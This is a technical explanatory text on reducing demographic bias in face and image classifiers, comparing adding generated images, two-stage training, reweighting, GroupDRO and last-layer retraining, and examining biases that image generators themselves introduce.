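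Their proof is by contradiction, but a shorter one follows from the example. 10% of the real women and 90% of the real men smile, and adding generated faces doesn't change those figures. If the label were independent of gender and source together, both figures would equal the overall share of smiling faces, which is impossible because they differ.

The standard example of blond hair in CelebA doesn't quite meet the theorem's condition, because women slightly outnumber men even among people who are not blond. The conclusion still holds, because the proof requires only that the share of blond people differ between women and men in the real images, and it clearly does.

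The theorem shows that a shortcut remains available, but a classifier may not use it. The theorem would also apply if 51% of the real men and 49% of the real women smiled, though the shortcut would then barely help the classifier. The source also has to be visible in the image. When generated images fill the gaps in the real set, neither gender nor source alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them, which may be harder than recognising a smile. Compton and colleagues make the same point about chest X-rays. Every pair of hospitals they tested had some correlation between hospital and disease, yet adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in fewer than half of the cases.

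The proof does not depend on how the added images were made, so the same reasoning should cover real photographs from a second collection, with G standing for CelebA or FFHQ. Networks can learn to recognise which collection a picture came from. Liu and He (2024) trained networks to do this in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, and accuracy exceeded 80% for 16 of the 20 combinations of collections they tried.

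Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these networks mostly detect traces of each picture's original resolution, which remain after the pictures are resized to the same dimensions. In a test with three collections, where guessing would score 33%, Liu and He's human experts averaged 45.4%, while a network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the pictures by content instead, the collections became almost impossible to tell apart. They studied general web pictures, but face pictures are resized in the same way. A network may therefore still easily detect whether a portrait came from FFHQ or CelebA, even if cropping both to the same frame makes them look alike to a person.

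### Generated faces first, photographs second

Qraitem and colleagues avoid the shortcut by never showing the classifier both kinds of image in the same stage of training. Their method, From Fake to Real, has two stages:

1. Generate the same number of images for every group with Stable Diffusion, and train the classifier on these alone.
2. Continue training the same classifier on the real photographs, either in the ordinary way or with a correction for bias such as GroupDRO.

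In the first stage, gender doesn't predict the label, so the network has to learn what a smile looks like. In the second, every image is real, so the network can't predict the label from whether an image is real or generated. But the real images are still biased, and Qraitem and colleagues acknowledge that the network may relearn some of that bias.

They tested the method on CelebA-HQ, with smiling as the target and gender as the bias attribute. They made five versions of the dataset, with bias ratios from 90% to 99.9%, by discarding photographs from the rare groups. The table gives averages over all five, with ordinary training in both stages.

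| Images in the first stage | Worst group | Average of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (photographs only) | 58.9% | 81.2% |
| Generated, as biased as the photographs | 69.6% | 84.4% |
| Generated from prompts that don't mention gender | 77.6% | 86.4% |
| Generated, equal numbers in each group | 82.3% | 88.6% |

In the second row, which serves as a control, generated faces with the same bias as the photographs raised worst-group accuracy by 10.7 points, almost half of the full 23.4-point gain. Some of the benefit therefore comes from training on more faces, even if the groups remain unbalanced. Balancing the groups accounts for the other 12.7 points.

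On the same collection, mixing improved worst-group accuracy for a different type of network, a vision transformer, but training in turn improved it far more. Worst-group accuracy was 54.2% with photographs alone, 60.1% with a balanced generated set mixed in, 64.9% with generated faces filling the gaps, and 82.8% with the two-stage method. The last three used the same number of generated faces.

It is less clear why the second stage doesn't undo the first, but part of the reason may be that the second stage changes the network very little. Qraitem and colleagues searched for the best learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, separately for each method and bias ratio. The rates they list for From Fake to Real go down to 10⁻⁹, a hundredth of the lowest rate for any other method. If those rates are for the second stage, then in some settings it hardly changed what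 the network had learned from generated faces.

#### An older version with rendered faces

Training on artificial faces before real ones is older than text-to-image models. In *Can Synthetic Faces Undo the Damage of Dataset Bias To Face Recognition*, Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2018) used a statistical model built from 3D scans of 200 heads to render a million pictures of 20,000 invented people in varied poses and lighting. They trained a face recognition network on these pictures, then continued training it on about 455,000 real photographs.

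This raised accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person, from 94.1% to 96.0%. With rendered faces and only a quarter of the photographs, accuracy was 93.8%, about the same as with all the photographs and no rendered faces. The network evidently kept what it learned in the first stage even after training on a large real collection. The rendered faces didn't need to be realistic to be useful. They had no beards or detailed skin texture, and a network trained on them alone reached only 80.1%.

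The rendered faces did need to be varied. When Kortylewski and colleagues rendered only faces turned less than 35 degrees to either side, accuracy fell to 93.1%, below the result without any rendered faces. This resembles the difference between biased and balanced generated faces in the table above, although the bias here was in head pose. The researchers did not measure accuracy by gender or race, or try mixing real and rendered images.

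#### Reversing the order

Qraitem and colleagues tested the order of the training stages on images of animals instead of faces. The task was to recognise big dogs, small dogs, landbirds and waterbirds, each of which usually appears against one kind of background. Worst-group accuracy was 30.6% with real images alone, 51.2% with generated images alone, 59.6% with real images first and generated ones second, and 72.6% in the recommended order, with generated images first and real ones second. They suggest that a network trained last on generated images overfits to them. The average accuracy over groups was nearly the same in either order, 82.8% and 83.4%, so the order mainly affected the rare combinations of animal and background.

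The reverse order can work well for faces. AIM-Fair trains on photographs first and generated faces second, and it substantially raised worst-group accuracy for smiling even when it updated every weight. Luo and colleagues also finish with generated images, but use them to retrain only the last layer. Training on the two kinds of image in separate stages may matter more than which comes first.

### Signs that mixed classifiers use the source

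Training on real and generated images in turn gave better results than mixing them, but this doesn't prove that the source shortcut caused the difference. Qraitem and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by testing their animal classifiers on real and generated pictures separately.

| | Real, worst group | Real, average | Generated, worst group | Generated, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set mixed in | 48.9% | 76.8% | 80.7% | 91.1% |
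| Gaps filled | 59.5% | 75.6% | 68.7% | 82.5% |
| Two stages | 72.6% | 83.4% | 89.2% | 96.3% |

With a balanced generated set mixed in, the worst group was 28 points below the average on real pictures but only 10 points below it on generated ones. This fits the shortcut explanation, since the background predicts the animal only in the real part of the training set. If the classifier also uses the shortcut with the set with filled gaps, it should fail on generated pictures of combinations that are common in reality, because it has learned the opposite rule for generated pictures. The published figures don't show which group was worst, so they can't confirm this.

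Qraitem and colleagues also plotted the features that each network computes from a picture. Real and generated pictures formed separate clusters in the mixed networks but were closer together in the two-stage network. This is weak evidence that the mixed networks used an image's source as a shortcut, because features can record the source even when the network has had no chance to use it that way. Compton and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the features of networks trained to detect disease, and it could tell hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals whose X-rays were not used to train the network.

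Another experiment by Qraitem and colleagues is weak evidence against the shortcut explanation. They blurred, pixelated and added noise to the generated faces for UTKFace, which should make them easier to tell from real ones. Worst-group accuracy fell by 7.0 points when generated faces filled the gaps in the real data, 7.3 when a balanced generated set was mixed in, and 5.6 with two-stage training. If mixing failed mainly because the classifier could tell real faces from generated ones, accuracy should have fallen much more with mixing than with two-stage training. But the results varied widely between runs, and the generated faces may already have been easy to detect.

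The theorem concerns only the number of images, so a developer can get around it by weighting them. In the example with smiling faces, a developer who adds the balanced set can give each of the 100 real smiling women and 100 real unsmiling men nine times the weight. Smiling faces then have half of the weight in every combination of gender and source, which removes the shortcut. This can't work if the developer only filled the gaps, because there are no generated unsmiling women to weight.

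Qraitem and colleagues tried corrections of this kind, which treat each combination of source, bias attribute and label separately. When a balanced set was mixed in, the corrections raised average worst-group accuracy across their three collections from 52.6% to 69.0%, almost as high as the 70.3% that the two-stage method reached without any correction. A developer who knows the gender and source of every image can therefore recover, on average, most of the worst-group accuracy lost by mixing.

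### Retraining only the last layer

Basu and colleagues changed the second stage. Their network turns each image into a list h of 2,048 numbers, called features, and its last layer computes a score w·h + b for each class. After training the whole network on generated images, they fit only w and b to the real photographs, which adjusts about 4,000 of the network's more than 23 million parameters. The last layer can still give too much weight to a feature linked to gender, but training on the biased photographs can't change how the features are computed.

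They compared this with two ways of mixing. The generated images come from their cluster method, and the figures are worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | CelebA, blond hair | UTKFace, gender |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 47.8% | 74.3% |
| All photographs plus a balanced generated set | 48.3% | 74.8% |
| A mixture with all groups equal | 46.7% | 70.4% |
| Generated images only | 83.9% | 66.9% |
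| Generated images, then the last layer on photographs | 84.1% | 76.0% |

On CelebA, mixing real and generated images did not improve results. The two-stage method did very well, but nearly all of its gain came from the first stage, which used only generated images. The second stage, which used real photographs, added only 0.2 points. The generator had been trained on CelebA, which probably explains why its images were such a good substitute for real ones.

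On UTKFace, neither mixing nor the two-stage method improved much on ordinary training. Ordinary training scored 74.3%, mixing 74.8% and the two-stage method 76.0%. The generated images were also worse here. A classifier trained only on them scored below ordinary training, and its score recovered only when photographs were used as well.

The source shortcut could explain the failure on CelebA, but so could dilution of the generated images among the photographs. Basu and colleagues usually kept about 15,000 generated images, compared with 162,770 photographs. If they used the same number in the mixture, the share of men with blond hair would have risen only from 2.0% to 6.8%, and the share of women from 24.2% to 26.1%. Gender would still have been a strong clue to hair colour, whether or not the network could tell generated images from photographs.

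Dilution can't explain why accuracy was still only 46.7% with the mixture that had equal groups, where gender alone gave no clue to hair colour. This is the best evidence from faces that something about combining the sources does harm. Basu and colleagues blame the mismatch between real and generated images, which includes the shortcut but isn't limited to it. A direct test would be to fill the gaps with real images of blond men held back from training, as the experiments on BFFHQ did with young men and old women, and see whether accuracy rises.

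#### A disappointing rerun

Basu and colleagues also ran From Fake to Real with its published code. On CelebA it reached 68.9% on the worst group, well above ordinary training but 7.5 points below their own method with plain prompts. On UTKFace it reached 67.4%, below the 74.3% of ordinary training. They argue that adjusting the whole network on biased photographs brings the bias back unless the settings are carefully tuned.

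Their own figures support this only when the bias is extreme. In the rerun, the second stage raised worst-group accuracy from 48.9% to 68.9% on the usual version of CelebA and from 66.1% to 67.4% on UTKFace. The weakness on CelebA was in the first stage, where Basu and colleagues reached 78.3% with plain prompts and a different loss. At a bias ratio of 99.9%, however, From Fake to Real ended at 22.8% on CelebA, below the 31.7% from ordinary training, probably because the photographs did undo what the network had learned.

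Adjusting the whole network can be the better choice if the photographs are balanced. When Basu and colleagues used equal numbers from each group in the second stage, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 88.8%. The same change lowered it slightly on UTKFace, to 74.6%, probably because the smallest group there has so few photographs. Balancing also requires gender labels for the photographs.

### When mixing helps

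Earlier GAN studies mixed real and generated faces and still reported gains. Ramaswamy and colleagues used matching pairs, which form a balanced set as defined above. These pairs outnumbered CelebA's photographs by about two to one and narrowed the gap in miss rates.

Sharmanska, Hendricks and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Examples for Addressing the Tyranny of the Majority*, used a GAN to make three altered copies of every CelebA photograph, one for each of the other combinations of age and gender. Training on the originals and copies together made the error rates for classifying smiling more equal across groups and had little effect on accuracy. The researchers also used the copies to check the classifier's answers. In one version, the classifier gives an answer only if its predictions for the original and the altered copies match. This reduces reliance on age and gender, but the predictions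 matched for only 17,237 of 20,000 test photographs, leaving 14% without an answer.

These studies show that mixing can reduce bias, so we shouldn't expect the source shortcut always to make it fail. They don't show that mixing is the best use of the images, because neither compared it with training in turn. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found only modest gains, and their method worked best for attributes with low to moderate skew. We would expect that from the theorem, since strongly skewed photographs offer a stronger shortcut. A2 fits the same pattern, since almost every young person it adds to BFFHQ should be a man, while more than 99% of the young people in the photographs are women.

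In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise COVID-19 in chest scans. They used 40,000 generated images, spread evenly over sex, age and diagnosis, and varied the amount of real data. They scored the classifiers on each of ten sex and age groups with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

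Mixing the generated scans with 500 real ones gave 0.157 for the worst group. Training on the same generated scans and then on 585 real ones gave 0.524. The extra 85 real scans can hardly explain the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that, with 80 generated scans for every real one, the real scans had too little influence to correct the generator's mistakes. This explanation doesn't involve a source shortcut. The generator also appears to have been trained on the test scans, which would inflate both results but not explain the difference between them.

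Mixing became useful with more real scans. The worst group scored 0.17 after training on all 58,499 real scans alone, 0.31 after training on the generated set mixed with 40,000 real scans, and 0.33 after training on the generated set mixed with all the real scans. These mixtures still did worse than training in turn with only 585 real scans.

The balance between real and generated images may therefore explain some of the conflicting results. Mixing failed with 80 generated scans for each real one, and in Basu and colleagues' CelebA experiment, which may have had about 11 photographs for each generated face. Mixing helped with the scans and in Ramaswamy and colleagues' work when neither source outnumbered the other by much more than two to one. UTKFace is an exception, because mixing barely helped there even though generated images probably outnumbered photographs by only about two to one.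 However, those generated images were poor.

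## Comparison with methods that add no images

A developer can also correct a biased classifier using only the photographs already in the training set, by changing how much each one counts or by retraining part of the network. These methods need no generator, and because every image is real, the classifier can't learn a shortcut based on whether an image is real or generated. Generated faces are therefore worth the extra work only where they outperform these methods.

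### Changing how much each photograph counts

Resampling makes the groups equal by discarding photographs from the larger ones or repeating photographs from the smaller ones. Reweighting keeps every photograph but gives those from smaller groups more weight in the loss. To give CelebA's 1,387 photographs of blond men the same total weight as its 71,629 photographs of non-blond women, each photograph of a blond man has to count about 52 times as much.

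GroupDRO sets the weights by error instead of group size. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replace the average loss with

max_g (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n_g images in group g. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. If blond men have an average loss of 0.9 and the other groups 0.2, training concentrates on blond men until another group does worse.

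Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods on CelebA, tuning each as thoroughly as ordinary training.

| Method | Gender labels for training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 79.7% |
| Equal weight for blond and non-blond faces | no | 82.9% |
| Equal weight for all four groups | yes | 84.3% |
| Discarding photographs until all four groups are equal | yes | 85.6% |
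| GroupDRO | yes | 86.9% |

The last three methods are too close to rank, since results varied by one to two points between runs. Discarding photographs works surprisingly well. It leaves only 5,548 of 162,770, about 3%, yet scores slightly above the 84.1% that Basu and colleagues, who tuned their settings less, reached with their best generated faces. This suggests that 1,387 blond men are enough for a classifier to learn from, and that CelebA's main problem is the uneven sizes of its groups.

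"No" in the table applies only to training, because Idrissi and colleagues used gender labels to choose the settings for every method. When settings were chosen without such labels, worst-group accuracy across the four benchmarks fell by an average of 10.4 points for discarding and 14.9 points for GroupDRO.

Reweighting and GroupDRO lose most of their effect once the network has memorised the rare faces, because the loss on those faces is then close to zero and multiplying it by 52 changes almost nothing. Discarding images mostly avoids this problem. When Sagawa and colleagues used GroupDRO to train a network on CelebA until it fitted the training set, the network classified every blond man in that set correctly but only 41.1% of the worst group in the test set. Ordinary training gave the same results. Stopping GroupDRO training early raised accuracy on the worst test group to 88.3%, and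 a strong penalty on large network weights raised it to 86.7%.

A linear classifier shows the same effect. Suppose it uses one feature, and the closest training faces from the two classes have values of 2 and 6. With enough training, the boundary ends up halfway between them, at 4, however much weight each face has. Discarding one of those two faces would move the boundary.

### Retraining the last layer or splitting it by gender

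Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that ordinary training already teaches the network what it needs. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks trained on biased images learn features of both the object and its background. The last layer then relies too much on the background. DFR has three steps:

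1. Train the network on all the photographs in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, and compute the features of a small set of images with equal groups.
3. Fit a new last layer to those features.

Only the small set needs group labels. The method can't help if the network has lost the useful feature before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found that this sometimes happens. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by selecting features from all the layers.

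SELF (selective last-layer finetuning) avoids group labels. It adjusts the last layer on held-out images where the finished network disagrees with a version saved earlier in training. These images are likely to include many rare combinations. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) reports that SELF comes close to DFR's results while using target labels for less than 3% of the held-out images.

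*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) proposes domain-independent training, which gives the network one classifier for women and another for men, on top of shared features. Each classifier trains on one gender only, so gender can't help it predict the label. For a new photograph, the method combines the two classifiers' scores. It needs gender labels for all the training images but not for new ones. Blond men remain rare, at 2% of the images that the men's classifier trains on.

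### When almost no rare examples are left

Basu and colleagues compared GroupDRO and SELF with adding generated faces, using both the usual training sets and versions with a bias ratio of 99.9%. The figures are worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| | CelebA, usual | CelebA, 99.9% | UTKFace, 90% | UTKFace, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.8 | 31.7 | 74.3 | 31.0 |
| GroupDRO | 88.9 | 27.2 | 81.6 | 30.5 |
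| SELF | 83.9 | 45.6 | 65.9 | 0.6 |
| Plain prompts | 76.4 | 77.1 | 62.0 | 67.8 |
| LoRA per group | 82.3 | 73.5 | 68.6 | 64.5 |
| DreamBooth per group | 82.1 | 78.8 | 57.9 | 66.9 |
| DreamBooth per cluster | 84.1 | 81.8 | 76.0 | 60.5 |

On the usual sets, GroupDRO beat every generative method. At 99.9%, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, and all four generative methods beat both GroupDRO and SELF by a wide margin.

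The severe versions contain very few rare examples. If Basu and colleagues kept all the bias-aligned photographs, UTKFace had about seven bias-conflicting ones left, for adult men and girls together. Suppose three of them show adult men. To match the 5,730 adult women, each of the three needs 1,910 times the weight of a photograph of a woman. The network can fit these three photographs by memorising the faces. Early stopping or a penalty may prevent that, but neither provides information about which features those three men share with other men.

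Sagawa and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their bird benchmark. Even with a strong penalty, GroupDRO's accuracy for the smallest group, which had 56 photographs, was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images. The gap for the largest group was 1.0 point. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) likewise reports that methods for reducing bias become much less effective when training data is limited.

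Plain prompts keep working because they don't depend on the rare photographs. Basu and colleagues used the same prompts for both versions, so the generator could supply as many adult men as before. There were too few photographs of blond men to fine-tune a generator on, so they took the generators fine-tuned on blond women and prompted them for men. The pictures got their look from CelebA's women, and the generators could depict men because Stable Diffusion had been trained on pictures from the web.

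The workaround was less successful on UTKFace, where generators trained on boys had to produce girls. Some of the generated images showed boys, many were grey, and others looked unlike the rest of the collection. Girls became the worst group for the cluster method, at 60.5%, and plain prompts did best.

The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. GroupDRO depends heavily on when training stops, and Basu and colleagues don't report retuning it for the severe versions. Their method also benefits from an extra loss, unrelated to the generated images, that pulls together the features of images with the same label. Without this loss, the cluster method scored 49.6% on the severe version of UTKFace instead of 60.5%, still well above GroupDRO.

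The severe CelebA is also unusual because it would have about 90 bias-conflicting photographs, while the original has 73,016. Nearly all of those in the original show non-blond women, and few developers would have trouble finding such photographs.

### Why an older GAN comparison came out differently

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared their matching GAN pairs with domain-independent training. Which method had the smaller gap in miss rates depended on an attribute's skew, the share of faces with the attribute that belong to the more common gender. Blond hair, for example, has a skew of 94%. For attributes with a skew below 70%, the gap was 6.0 points with the GAN pairs and 7.0 with domain-independent training. Above 70%, it was 23.9 points with the GAN pairs and 14.9 with domain-independent training.

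The GAN's advantage at low skew is well within the margin of error, and its average precision there was two points lower. Its disadvantage at high skew is more substantial. Generated faces therefore did worse than a method without them when the data was strongly skewed, which is the condition where they did better in Basu and colleagues' experiment.

The main difference between the generators is their training data. The GAN was trained only on the biased photographs, so it was weakest on the faces that were scarce in the classifier's training data. Earrings are an extreme case, because 97% of the people wearing them in CelebA are women. The GAN's latent direction for earrings had an average precision of 56.9 among women but 3.0 among men, and the figure for men is not far above that of a random ranking. Stable Diffusion's training data included many men with earrings from outside CelebA.

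Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) state in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* that, with unlimited data and a perfect generator, adding images to a group has the same effect as giving its existing images more weight. Any advantage over reweighting has to come from new combinations of features or from outside information in a pretrained generator.

The rival methods also had more real examples of the rare groups to learn from in the older comparison. CelebA has 1,387 blond men and about 900 men with earrings, so even "high skew" there left hundreds of examples. A2 also trains its GAN on the biased photographs, and it gained only 5.9 points on BFFHQ with 96 conflicting images, which fits this explanation. A direct test would run both kinds of generator on the same versions of CelebA, with skew ranging from mild to severe.

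Reweighting compared better with the GAN than domain-independent training did on the size of the gap. Over all the attributes, reweighting left a gap of 5.7 points, compared with 16.7 for the GAN. But its average precision was lower, at 79.6 against 81.5, and its bias amplification was −2.8, which means it overcorrected. The pattern was similar for resampling compared with CAT.

### Using generated faces and GroupDRO together

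Basu and colleagues also combined the two approaches on the severe CelebA, training first on images from their cluster method and then applying GroupDRO to the photographs. Worst-group accuracy was 64.4%, compared with 27.2% for GroupDRO alone. It was 81.8% when they retrained only the last layer on the photographs instead of using GroupDRO. GroupDRO probably changed the features the network had learned from the generated faces, and about 90 rare photographs were too few to preserve those features.

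Combining generated images with these methods works better when the bias is less extreme. Qraitem and colleagues averaged results over three image collections and bias ratios from 90% to 99.9%. Training on balanced generated images first raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points for both GroupDRO and resampling, and by 4 points for DFR. The two-stage method alone reached 70.3%, and adding GroupDRO or resampling raised that by only about three points, so most of the improvement came from the generated images.

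### What the other groups lose

Raising accuracy on a rare group usually lowers accuracy on other groups. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiment with early stopping, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 25.0% to 88.3% and lowered overall accuracy from 94.6% to 91.8%. Blond men make up only about 1% of the photographs, so their improvement added little more than half a point to the overall figure, and the other groups together must have lost more than three points. Adding generated faces did not preserve accuracy any better on the usual CelebA, where Basu and colleagues' cluster method averaged 88.4% over the four groups and GroupDRO averaged 92.9%.

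In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found that many fairness methods make every group worse off. They trained classifiers on CelebA with a penalty on the difference in miss rates between women and men. As they strengthened the penalty, the difference shrank, but accuracy fell even for the group with the lowest accuracy. For example, if two groups started at 95% and 85% accuracy and both ended at 80%, the gap would disappear but both groups would be worse off.

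To explain this, they split the difference in error between groups A and B into three parts:

|N_A + B_A + V_A − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|.

N is noise in the labels, B is the error of a model too simple to fit the data, and V is the extra error from learning on a limited sample. A large network can fit nearly every training image, so B is close to zero. N is zero under the paper's definition because each photograph has a single label. That leaves |V_A − V_B|, which appears only on new images.

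A penalty calculated on the training set therefore has almost nothing to correct. It can still shrink the gap between groups on new images by making the classifier worse overall. Zietlow and colleagues suspect that unsuitable generated images can do the same.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces the problem to the fairness measures, which require equal rates but don't specify how to reach them. When developers also maximise accuracy, lowering the better-off group's results often best meets both criteria.

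The formula also suggests reducing V for the worst-off group by using more varied images. Zietlow and colleagues use held-out photographs to find the group on which the classifier currently does worst, then edit faces with a GAN to make more training images for that group. Of the methods they tested, only this one improved accuracy for the disadvantaged groups.

The gap between groups can shrink even when every group gets worse, which is a good reason to distrust results that report only a gap, including several from the earlier GAN studies. Worst-group accuracy is safer because it can't rise if every group gets worse, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the better-off groups lost.

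### How many faces to generate for each group

Most of the experiments with generated faces used equal numbers per group or filled every group to the size of the largest. Ma and colleagues study mathematically whether filling the groups reduces the gap in miss rates, and whether some other allocation would be better.

Their starting point is how added examples move a classifier's decisions. Suppose a developer adds perfect images of blond men to CelebA until men are blond as often as women. For an ideal classifier, the log-odds of "blond" for a face x then rise by

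log(1 + (OR − 1) ω(x)),

where OR is the odds of being blond among women divided by the odds among men, and ω(x) is the share of men among the blond people who look like x. CelebA's counts give an OR of 15.4. For a face that only blond men resemble, ω is 1 and the odds are multiplied by 15.4, so a 10% probability of "blond" becomes 63%. For a face that only blond women resemble, ω is 0 and nothing changes.

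The main theorem covers filling all four groups to the size of the largest. It states that the gap shrinks by at least

K × (prevalence term + group-size term + class term) − C√ε.

The three terms measure how much more common the attribute is in one group of people than in the other, how unequal the two groups are in size, and how rare the attribute is overall. K and C are constants that depend on the data, and ε is the generator's error, weighted by how many images it adds to each group.

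The theorem requires the attribute to be rarer in the disadvantaged group and no more common than 50% in either group. The other group must also be larger even among people without the attribute. Blond hair in CelebA barely meets these conditions, since women make up 51.7% of the non-blond faces. BFFHQ does not, because nearly all its women are young. The theorem also requires the disadvantaged group to be over-represented among the faces with the attribute that the classifier narrowly misses, which can't be checked from the counts.

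Making every group the same size may not be best, because some groups can still be harder to classify than others. Ma and colleagues therefore propose a search called ACASA. It starts with no generated data, tries adding or removing some in one group at a time, and tests each option on held-out real data. It rejects options that lower accuracy too much, picks the remaining one with the smallest gap between groups, and repeats until no option helps enough.

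In a simulation with 15 numerical features, they compared reweighting with SMOTE, an older technique that creates new examples between existing neighbours.

| | Gap in miss rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 28.0 points | 61.9% |
| Equal groups, reweighting | 23.6 points | 73.5% |
| Equal groups, SMOTE | 21.4 points | 75.6% |
| ACASA, reweighting | 16.7 points | 73.1% |
| ACASA, SMOTE | 14.5 points | 75.3% |

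Tuning the number of examples per group reduced the gap by 6.9 points with either reweighting or SMOTE, while switching from reweighting to SMOTE reduced it by 2.2 points. A developer may therefore gain more from this tuning than from generating new examples.

Ma and colleagues did not run any tests on faces. Their real data was COMPAS, a set of criminal records, from which they predicted reoffending within two years using six inputs and a simple linear model. On this data, too, ACASA reduced the gap between men and women. Running the search on faces would require training a neural network several times for every option.

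The guarantees may also be too weak for images, because they measure the generator's error, ε, by how easily an ideal observer could tell its output from real data. If a detector can separate real from generated faces 95% of the time, ε is at least 0.9 for each group that receives generated faces. Filling CelebA's groups would make 43% of the training set generated, so the weighted error would be at least about 0.39. Another theorem keeps the classifier's error, averaged over the four groups, within twice the weighted error of the best possible, but here that allows a gap of 78 percentage points. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that generated faces will work well in this situation, though they still can, since a visible trace of the generator need not affect how a classifier judges hair.

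## Biases that generated faces bring with them

Choosing how many faces to generate for each group helps only if the generator produces those faces. A developer who requests 5,000 images of girls may get some images of boys, many images of the same few girls, or mislabeled images of girls. These faults arise at different stages, from the photographs used to train the generator to the checks on its finished images, and correcting one can bring back another.

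### Skew from the generator's training photographs

About 4% of the faces in FFHQ are Black. A generator trained on FFHQ might reproduce that share, or it might make rare faces even rarer.

Maluleke and colleagues found that GANs reproduce the racial makeup of their training data. They trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a variant of StyleGAN2 for small training sets, on sets of 12,000 FairFace photographs in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the people were Black and the rest White. Crowd workers then judged the race of 1,000 generated faces from each version, and of 1,000 from a version trained on FFHQ. For every version, the racial shares among the generated faces matched those in the training data within the margin of error. *Balanced Face Dataset* (Mekonnen, 2023) reports a similar result. Among 10,000 random faces from a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, a classifier labelled 68.4% White and 4.5% Black, close to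 the 69% and 4% that crowd workers found in the FFHQ photographs.

Perera and Patel (2023) found in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* that the demographics of faces from diffusion models differed more from the training data. By the labels they used, FFHQ is 55.3% female, but 58% of the faces from a model trained on it were female. People over 50 were also rarer in the generated faces than in FFHQ. Perera and Patel trained a second model on FairFace's 28,760 Black and White faces, and the White share rose from 57.5% in the training data to 66% in the generated faces.

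These results conflict less than they seem to. With 1,000 images and an even split, the margin of error is about three points either way, so Maluleke and colleagues could have missed a shift as small as the one in gender, but would have noticed one of 8.5 points. Perera and Patel used a classifier to label the generated faces, and its errors could have exaggerated the shift. To produce the whole shift, though, it would have to label a fifth of the Black faces White. Its error rate on photographs was 3%, though it may do worse on generated images.

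Balancing the generator's training photographs by gender did not reliably balance the faces it produced. Perera and Patel trained diffusion models on FFHQ subsets with equal numbers of women and men. The models produced mostly women after training on 300 or 10,000 photographs, more men than women after 1,000, and a nearly even mix after 700 or 5,000. These results show no trend with the number of photographs, so much of the variation may be chance differences between training runs. GANs trained on the larger balanced sets stayed closer to an even mix.

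Chance is a weaker explanation for the results in *Gaussian Harmony* (Pal, Kannan and colleagues, 2023), which came from the same university and found biases in the same directions. Its diffusion models generated too many women when trained on FFHQ, too many men when trained on FairFace, and too many young people in both cases, even when the training set was balanced. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may add its own bias, and they tried to allow for this by also running it on real photographs. Balancing also made the images worse, since it meant discarding photographs. On FairFace, the FID rose from 17.4 to 23.0 for faces under 40 and from 25.6 to 28.5 for older ones.

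*Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) found evidence that the biases of a GAN's discriminator do not come only from its training data. In StyleGAN3, a successor to StyleGAN2, the discriminator's scores were strongly correlated with an image's colour and brightness. Since a generator learns from these scores, the biases could affect which faces it makes.

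#### Truncation

The largest distortion in these studies came from a setting that users choose after training. Truncation moves each latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + γ(w − w̄).

Truncation has no effect at γ = 1, and at γ = 0 the generator makes the same average face every time. Values in between give fewer flawed images, and crowd workers preferred images made at γ = 0.5 to untruncated ones 58.7% of the time.

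However, the average FFHQ face looks like the majority of faces in the dataset. Truncation at γ = 0.5 reduced the share of Black faces in the sample from 4% to 0%. When 80% of the training faces were Black, truncation instead made White faces rarer. A developer who wants rare faces should therefore leave truncation off and remove flawed images afterwards. Maluleke and colleagues suggest testing whether guidance, the setting that makes a text-to-image model follow its prompt more closely, has a similar effect.

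#### Correcting the mix during generation

If retraining the generator is impractical or does not help, developers can change how they sample from it. Mekonnen fitted a direction in StyleGAN's latent space for each racial group and added it to random vectors. The share of faces that the classifier assigned to the requested group rose from 4.5% to 63.3% for Black faces, from 8.8% to 42.3% for Asian faces and from 9.8% to 25.9% for Indian faces. The method discards faces that the classifier assigns to other groups, so it generates nearly four faces for every Indian face it keeps.

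Luan, Ng and Ling (2026), in *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, correct a whole batch of faces at once. Their algorithm makes a batch of about 20 faces, and a classifier estimates the probability that each belongs to each group. The average of these probabilities is the batch's mix, p̂. The algorithm then works backwards through the generation steps to find small nudges u_t to the images that reduce

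KL(p̂ ‖ target) + (ρ/2) ∫ ‖u_t‖² dt,

and repeats the process about ten times. The first term measures how far the mix is from the target. The second penalises large nudges, which would make the faces look unnatural.

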